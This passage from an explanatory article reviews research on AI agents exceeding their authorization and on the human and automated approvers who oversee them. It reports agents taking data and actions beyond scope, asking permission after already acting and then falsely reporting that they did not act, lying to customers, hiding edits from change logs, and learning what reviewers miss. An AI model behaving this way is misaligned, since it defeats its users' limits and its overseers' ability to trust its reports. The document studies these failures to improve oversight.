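The gap in the example is about as large as the real one, but it appears only because agents notice obvious limits more often, and noticing a limit makes them ask. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but two tasks in the same area can still differ in how obvious the limit is.

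The timing of the questions is a second difficulty. Of the 313 overstepping runs that contained a question, 214 had none until after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. Counting these 214 as runs without a question widens the gap to 4.9% against 25.2%, but biases the comparison in the other direction. An agent that oversteps at its second step has had only one step in which to ask first, while an agent that never oversteps has had the whole run.

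The simulated user is also unusually helpful. It knows exactly which actions are off limits, replies at once and doesn't give in to clever arguments. Zhang and colleagues say that researchers would need to study real users before treating the association as a benefit of asking. An experiment could settle the narrower question of whether asking helps with this simulated user. It would give the same agents the same tasks and randomly vary whether they can ask questions.

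### Shortcuts that look useful

In AuthorizationBench, all four models completed most of the tasks. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of models, from weak to strong. It defines a boundary with four parts: the data an agent may use, the tools it may use, the scope of the task, and how long it may continue. An agent drifts if it crosses any part of this boundary while pursuing the user's goal, without an attacker telling it to.

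The benchmark has 648 tasks in seven subject areas. Each can be done with permitted actions alone, but a permitted step also returns some detail that makes an unauthorized next step look natural. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email needs only the contact record it has been given, but an agent that drifts also looks through private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the email. Taking more data than the task needs was by far the most common kind of drift, and it tended to happen early.

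Here are six of the 13 models:

| Model | Task success | Drift | Success without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models rank differently when only success without drift counts. Qwen3.6-35B had the highest task success of all 13 models but the third-lowest success without drift, so a developer who chose by task success alone would have picked one of the models that overstepped most. Ministral-3-14B, a model of middling ability, had the highest success without drift.

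Cao and colleagues conclude that more capable models drift more, but ability seems to matter mainly up to the point where an agent can do the task. Part of the trend arises because a model that does little has few chances to overstep. Llama-4-Maverick hardly ever drifted, but it also failed most tasks in the runs where it didn't drift. Among the six models with task success above 90%, drift ranged from 43% to 61%, and the largest Qwen model drifted slightly less than the smallest. This fits AuthorizationBench, where task completion and overstepping were unrelated.

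Changing the software around the model did not solve the problem. For example, when a planner wrote out the steps and an executor then carried them out, agents drifted less but also completed far fewer tasks without drifting.

As Cao and colleagues point out, this is a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents drift in ordinary use. They kept a task only if two trial models drifted in at least two of eight attempts, which raises the rates by design. For 86% of the tasks they analyzed, at least one model finished without drifting, so drift was usually avoidable. But when people checked 20 tasks, they found a workable permitted route in only 70%. The boundary also depends partly on unstated professional norms. Some users would be glad to have the customer records checked for a better email, and an agent can't tell from the instruction alone whether its user is one of them.

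Cao and colleagues removed the unauthorized steps from the record before judging whether the agent had done the task, so those steps could not count in its favor. An ordinary grader would see the improved email and might prefer it. Training on that grader's judgment would then reward the agent for reading the manager's mailbox.

### Asking for permission afterwards

Both benchmarks mainly concern what the agent does, but GPT-6.1 Astra also fell short in describing what it had done. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) studied the two failures together and found that some agents perform a forbidden action and then ask for permission as if they had not yet done it. When the approver refuses, the agent reports that it could not do the task because it lacked permission. The request looks routine to the approver and the report looks careful to the user, but the log shows that the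 action had already succeeded.

The CAPE-Bench benchmark has 24 task templates, covering work such as exporting data, granting access and making backups. Each template has two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line in a policy, a message from the owner or the status of a ticket. That fact makes an important action authorized in one version and unauthorized in the other. The task, tools and random seed are the same, so a difference in an agent's behavior between the versions can be traced to that fact. An agent can't handle both versions correctly by always acting or by never acting.

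A violation is informed if the agent had already read the deciding fact. For four open models, the table shows how often the agent committed a violation after reading that fact, and what share of the reports that followed an informed violation were false. Multiplying the two rates and scaling to 1,000 runs gives the approximate number of misreported violations, if every violation leads to a report.

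| Model | Violated | False reports after a violation | Misreported violations per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 5% | 7 |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% | 4 |
| Muse | 3% | 71% | 21 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% | 9 |

Gemma-4 violated its limits about four times as often as Muse, but Muse misreported about three times as many violations. A supervisor who relied on the agents' own reports would overestimate Muse's safety.

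Fayyazi and colleagues then examined 1,081 informed violations by three models. When the agent asked for permission after acting, its report was false 70% of the time, compared with 8% otherwise. People who labeled a sample of 110 runs without knowing the earlier labels got almost the same figures. Of the 61 late requests in that sample, 51 were worded as if the agent had not yet acted.

The gap between 70% and 8% partly reflects differences between the models. Muse asked afterwards in 43% of its informed violations, and about 70% of its reports were false whether it had asked or not. Gemma-4 and gpt-oss seldom asked afterwards and seldom gave false reports. Pooling the three models therefore overstates how strongly a late request predicts a false report. When Fayyazi and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same template, a false report was 2.8 times as likely after a late request.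 A supervisor could treat a late request from Gemma-4 or gpt-oss as a strong warning, since their false reports were 11 to 23 times as common after one, but a late request from Muse added almost no information beyond the violation itself.

A false report could be an honest mistake if the agent had lost track of its actions. To test this, Fayyazi and colleagues showed the agent the true activity log just before it wrote the report. After late requests, the share of false reports fell only from 80% to 71%, so missing information explains little of the problem. This doesn't prove that the agent intended to deceive. It may be continuing the conversation in the usual way, since a refusal normally means that the action did not happen.

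Agents can also make false statements before they break a rule. Fayyazi and colleagues looked at 894 changes to customer records on τ²-bench by four older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini. For 26% of the 227 changes that broke the rules, the agent first told the customer something untrue that made the change look permitted, for example that a booking was less than 24 hours old. It never did this before any of the 667 permitted changes.

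Fayyazi and colleagues also built a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Checking proposed actions with it reduced the number of violations.

### Paying for timing and truth

A designer who wants agents to ask permission might add a reward for permission requests. The late requests in CAPE-Bench show how an agent could collect that reward without respecting anyone's decision. Suppose the user would refuse an action if they knew the facts. In the first column of this table, the agent earns 1 for completing the action and 0.3 for any permission request. The second column also checks timing, so the agent earns the 0.3 only if it asks before acting and the 1 only if the approver has already agreed. The third also checks truth, and replaces the other rewards with a penalty of 1 if the agent makes a false statement to the approver or in the final report.

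| What the agent does | Any request | Timing checked | Timing and truth checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks first and accepts the refusal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Acts, asks, then reports that it had no permission and did not act | 1.3 | 0 | −1 |
| Gets approval with a false statement, then acts | 1.3 | 1.3 | −1 |
| Acts without asking and admits it | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first reward scheme, the honest agent gets the least reward. The agent that acts first and asks later gets the full reward for the task plus the reward for asking, so training would teach it to treat the request as a formality. Raising the reward for requests doesn't help, because the dishonest agents get it too.

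Checking that the agent asked before it acted removes the gain from late requests. It doesn't help against an agent that asks at the right time but misleads the approver, as the τ²-bench agents misled their customers. The confirmation training by Sha and colleagues has this gap because it answered requests yes or no at random, whether or not they were true. The HiL-Bench reward depends on whether a question is useful, but not on whether the agent has already acted.

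Only the third reward makes asking honestly the best choice. It also gives an agent that has already exceeded its authorization a reason to admit it, since admitting scores 0 and hiding loses 1 point. A designer would probably want to penalize the violation as well. That penalty must depend on the log, not the agent's report, because penalizing only admitted violations would teach the agent to conceal them.

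Under this reward, the agent would still do best by asking before every action, even those it is already allowed to take. Paired tasks like those in CAPE-Bench would help. In the authorized version, the designer could penalize asking instead of rewarding it, so that the agent earns the most reward by reading the fact that shows it is authorized and then acting. The designer could base the penalties for overstepping on AuthorizationBench's contracts, although an agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of action the contracts list.

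All of this requires a log that the agent can't alter. Fayyazi and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview hid unauthorized edits from the change history. It also requires someone to compare the agent's statements with the log. Fayyazi and colleagues used a judge model for this, which found about 87% of the false reports in one check. If a judge missed 13% of false statements to the approver, the agent in the third row would earn

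0.13 × 1.3 − 0.87 × 1 = −0.70

on average, so honesty would still pay better. Misleading the approver would earn more than the 0.3 for honest asking only if the judge missed more than about 57% of the false statements. But training would favor whichever false statements the judge tends to miss, so the share it misses would probably rise as the agent learned.

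## Approvers who stop checking

Rewarding an agent for asking honestly does little good if the approver says yes without reading the request. Coding agents ask so often that this has become a practical problem. By default, Claude Code used to ask for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Anthropic attributes these high rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop looking closely at what they approve.

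A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most proposals may be good. If the approver never rejects a good proposal, the rejection rate is (1 − p)d, where p is the chance that a proposal is good and d is the share of bad proposals the approver catches. A rejection rate of 3% could mean that 3% of proposals are bad and the approver catches them all, or that 30% are bad and the approver catches a tenth of them.

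Other evidence does suggest that people avoid reviewing. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found people who had stopped reviewing the agent's actions because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell them enough. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

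### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic measured the catch rate directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer, described below, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

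The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous prompt would appear. If the late dangerous prompts went mostly to people who click quickly, tiredness explains only part of the fall.

People and the automated reviewer also missed many of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through, so a person checking after it would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

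### A model in the approver's place

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model acting as a classifier handles most approvals. Actions that only read or search go ahead without review, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo with version control. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

It works in two stages. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far:

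| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real oversteps missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed most of the needless blocks but let more oversteps through. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex. Its agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and has to request approval for anything outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides these requests. Of 10,000 actions in an illustrative example from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask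 the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. It also approved 99.1% of sampled real requests that users had approved. The second test uses the users' decisions as the correct answers, but Anthropic's study gives reason to doubt them.

Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewer from the main agent because training the main agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat the boundary as an obstacle, as execution reward does in the refund example. The separation doesn't remove this pressure, since the main agent could learn what the reviewer approves. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer and stops the agent after repeated denials.

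Anthropic and OpenAI differ on what information the reviewer should receive. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the explanations cannot sway it toward approval. Including them and the output of the agent's tools made the classifier worse at catching oversteps. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool output. This gives it more evidence about where an instruction came from, but also exposes it to persuasion and planted commands.

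### What remains of the person's authorization

A person who approves a new action authorizes it at that moment. A classifier can only judge whether the user has already authorized an action, so any action it passes by mistake is still unauthorized.

Anthropic's classifier treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but counted something the user had said as consent. In one case, it counted a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

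The user still authorizes actions in advance, through the original instruction and settings that specify trusted services and blocked actions, but rarely decides case by case. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts its work after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can then approve one denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. Some of the reviewer's limits therefore override the user's explicit permission, as do some limits in Claude Code. To send secrets outside the organization, for example, a Claude Code user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

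By November 12, 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What the agent learns from a tired approver

Suppose the shop's refund agent is right 85% of the time, and its approver gradually stops reading. Acting without asking is worth 8.5 − 6 = 2.5 to the shop, whatever the approver does. The value of asking depends on the catch rate:

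| Catch rate d | Asking beats acting when p is below | Asking, value to the shop | Asking, approval reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 3.5 | 7.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 7.85 |

Under outcome reward, the agent's reward equals the value to the shop. At d = 0.1, acting earns 2.5 and asking earns 1.1, so a well-trained agent stops asking an approver who no longer reads the requests. Below p = 0.5, asking still beats acting, but both lose money, so the agent does better by abstaining.

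The catch rates in Anthropic's study are low enough to have this effect. The threshold is about 0.71 at a catch rate of 17% and falls to zero at 5%, where even an agent that is always wrong does no better by asking than by acting. These rates are for dangerous commands, not refunds, but they show how quickly an approver can become worthless to an agent trained on outcomes.

Under approval reward, the agent keeps asking for approval. The approver seems to be in control because every refund has an approval, but the shop's gain falls from 6.5 to 1.1.

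If the agent cannot act without approval, as at the edge of Codex's sandbox, outcome reward cannot train it to skip the approver. The agent then loses 2 in reward for each request, even though the approver catches almost nothing.

### A feedback loop between approvers and training

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that weak oversight can make itself worse through training. A tired approver accepts a plan because it reads fluently. If the developer counts that approval as a success in training, the agent learns to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which give the next approver less reason to look closely.

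The paper cites earlier research to support the first part of this argument. People accept wrong suggestions from automated systems, and sustained use of AI can weaken the skills needed for oversight. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents often assume that the agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Some of the evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so it may not apply equally to approving commands.

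Mitchell and colleagues predict the rest. They call the loop "potential" and report no experiment that runs all of it. Such an experiment would train one agent on approvals from tired people and another on approvals from alert people, then test whether new approvers check the first agent's requests less carefully. The work on persuading evaluators supports one step, since it found that training on imperfect human judgments can teach a model to win approval for wrong answers. It did not test whether those answers make people worse at judging later ones.

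The loop also requires developers to use approvals in training. If they train on outcomes instead, a slower loop can still form. As the approver's catch rate falls, the agent asks for approval less often, so the approver gets less practice and the catch rate falls further. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people who seldom have to step in become less able to do so. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

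An automated approver doesn't tire, which would break the link between fatigue and reward, but the agent could still learn which oversteps it passes.

### Fewer prompts

The most direct remedy is to ask people less often and only about important actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action for the first 25 prompts, then loses two percentage points per prompt until the catch rate reaches 20%. By the 50th prompt, this reviewer catches half. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a test on 125 coding actions, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the 64% of actions that a model rated riskiest let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan notes that the benefit of asking less follows from the assumed fatigue and that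 only a study with real people could confirm it.

An experiment with people is less encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to allow or deny every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

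| | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model handles some | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The two groups with fewer prompts were no more careful. Most people in the third group chose "ask" for most kinds of action, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. They saw only the prompts that their own rules produced, and some joined after random assignment had ended, so their results are harder to compare. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, in which case removing some would not help.

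Huang and Zhou suggest sorting actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. A change to a local file would go through without approval, while a payment or a deletion from a live database would need a person to approve it. Categories that are too broad cause safe actions to be blocked, and categories that are too narrow are hard to maintain. *Let the Agent Do It?* also proposes that the approval prompt show whether the user could recover from the action.

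Sorting by reversibility leaves some unauthorized actions unreviewed. More than a third of the oversteps in AuthorizationBench were in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm, and many such actions would go unreviewed. A person can undo a reversible action only after noticing it. The effect of an action may also depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the name looks harmless, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoices.

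### Better prompts take longer to read

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help people notice such cases. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces. These are the results for three of them:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
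| Full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The summary's advantage over the log, which contained the same facts, could be due to chance.

A slow, detailed prompt makes most sense for the few actions where an error would be very expensive. In the refund example at p = 0.8, suppose the short prompt still costs 2 and the summary, which takes about twice as long to read, costs 4. With the approval rates in the table, asking is worth about 0.9 to the shop with either prompt. The summary prevents more wrong refunds, but the extra reading time and the extra rejections of good refunds cancel the gain. If a wrong refund lost the shop 400 instead of 40, the summary would be worth about 22 more per proposal than the short prompt.

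The volunteers knew that unsafe requests were possible and saw many of them. Such requests are much rarer in ordinary work, and by the hundredth prompt an approver may pay no more attention to a detailed one than to a short one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new review interface that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

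### Planted test cases

An organization can measure how often an approver catches bad requests by planting known ones among the real requests, as Anthropic did in its study. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an approver who misses them could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The software must never carry out a planted request, and training should not penalize the agent for a request it didn't propose.

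Ten planted requests would usually distinguish an approver who catches half of the bad requests from one who catches a tenth, since the first would catch about five and the second about one. Distinguishing a 17% catch rate from a 5% one would take many more. The automated reviewer in Codex stopped for the user three times in 10,000 actions. With a reviewer like that, even ten planted requests over that many actions would outnumber the real ones.

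The result also applies only to errors like the planted ones. If an agent has learned to make a kind of error that people overlook, approvers could pass every test and still approve such errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge employees' performance.

### Leaving hurried approvals out of the reward

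A developer who trains on approvals could exclude those that came too quickly for the person to have read the request. Suppose the agent proposes 100 refunds, 80 of them right, and the approver reads half and approves the rest without reading them. If the unread half is typical, the approver approves 90 proposals, including ten wrong ones, and the agent is rewarded for all 90. Excluding the unread half removes half the data but makes the reward accurate, because the agent is rewarded for the 40 right refunds that remain and not for the ten wrong ones that the approver blocked.

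If people approve quickly because a proposal is clear, excluding quick approvals can understate how often the agent is right. Suppose 80 of 100 proposed refunds are right, and 60 of those are obvious. Excluding the 60 leaves 20 right and 20 wrong, so the agent appears to be right half the time instead of 80% of the time. The developer could have a second reviewer carefully check a random sample of the quick approvals to estimate how many were wrong, though this would take more human time.

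If a hurried approval earns a reward of 0 instead of being excluded from training, the agent can raise its reward by writing longer proposals that take more time to read. Approvers who know the minimum time can also just wait before they click.

Time is also an imperfect sign of attention. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who read the full log took longer than those who read the summary, yet approved slightly more unsafe requests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but when the code passed the available checks, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some had run checks that could not have revealed it. Many of those reviews would have seemed careful if judged by time alone.
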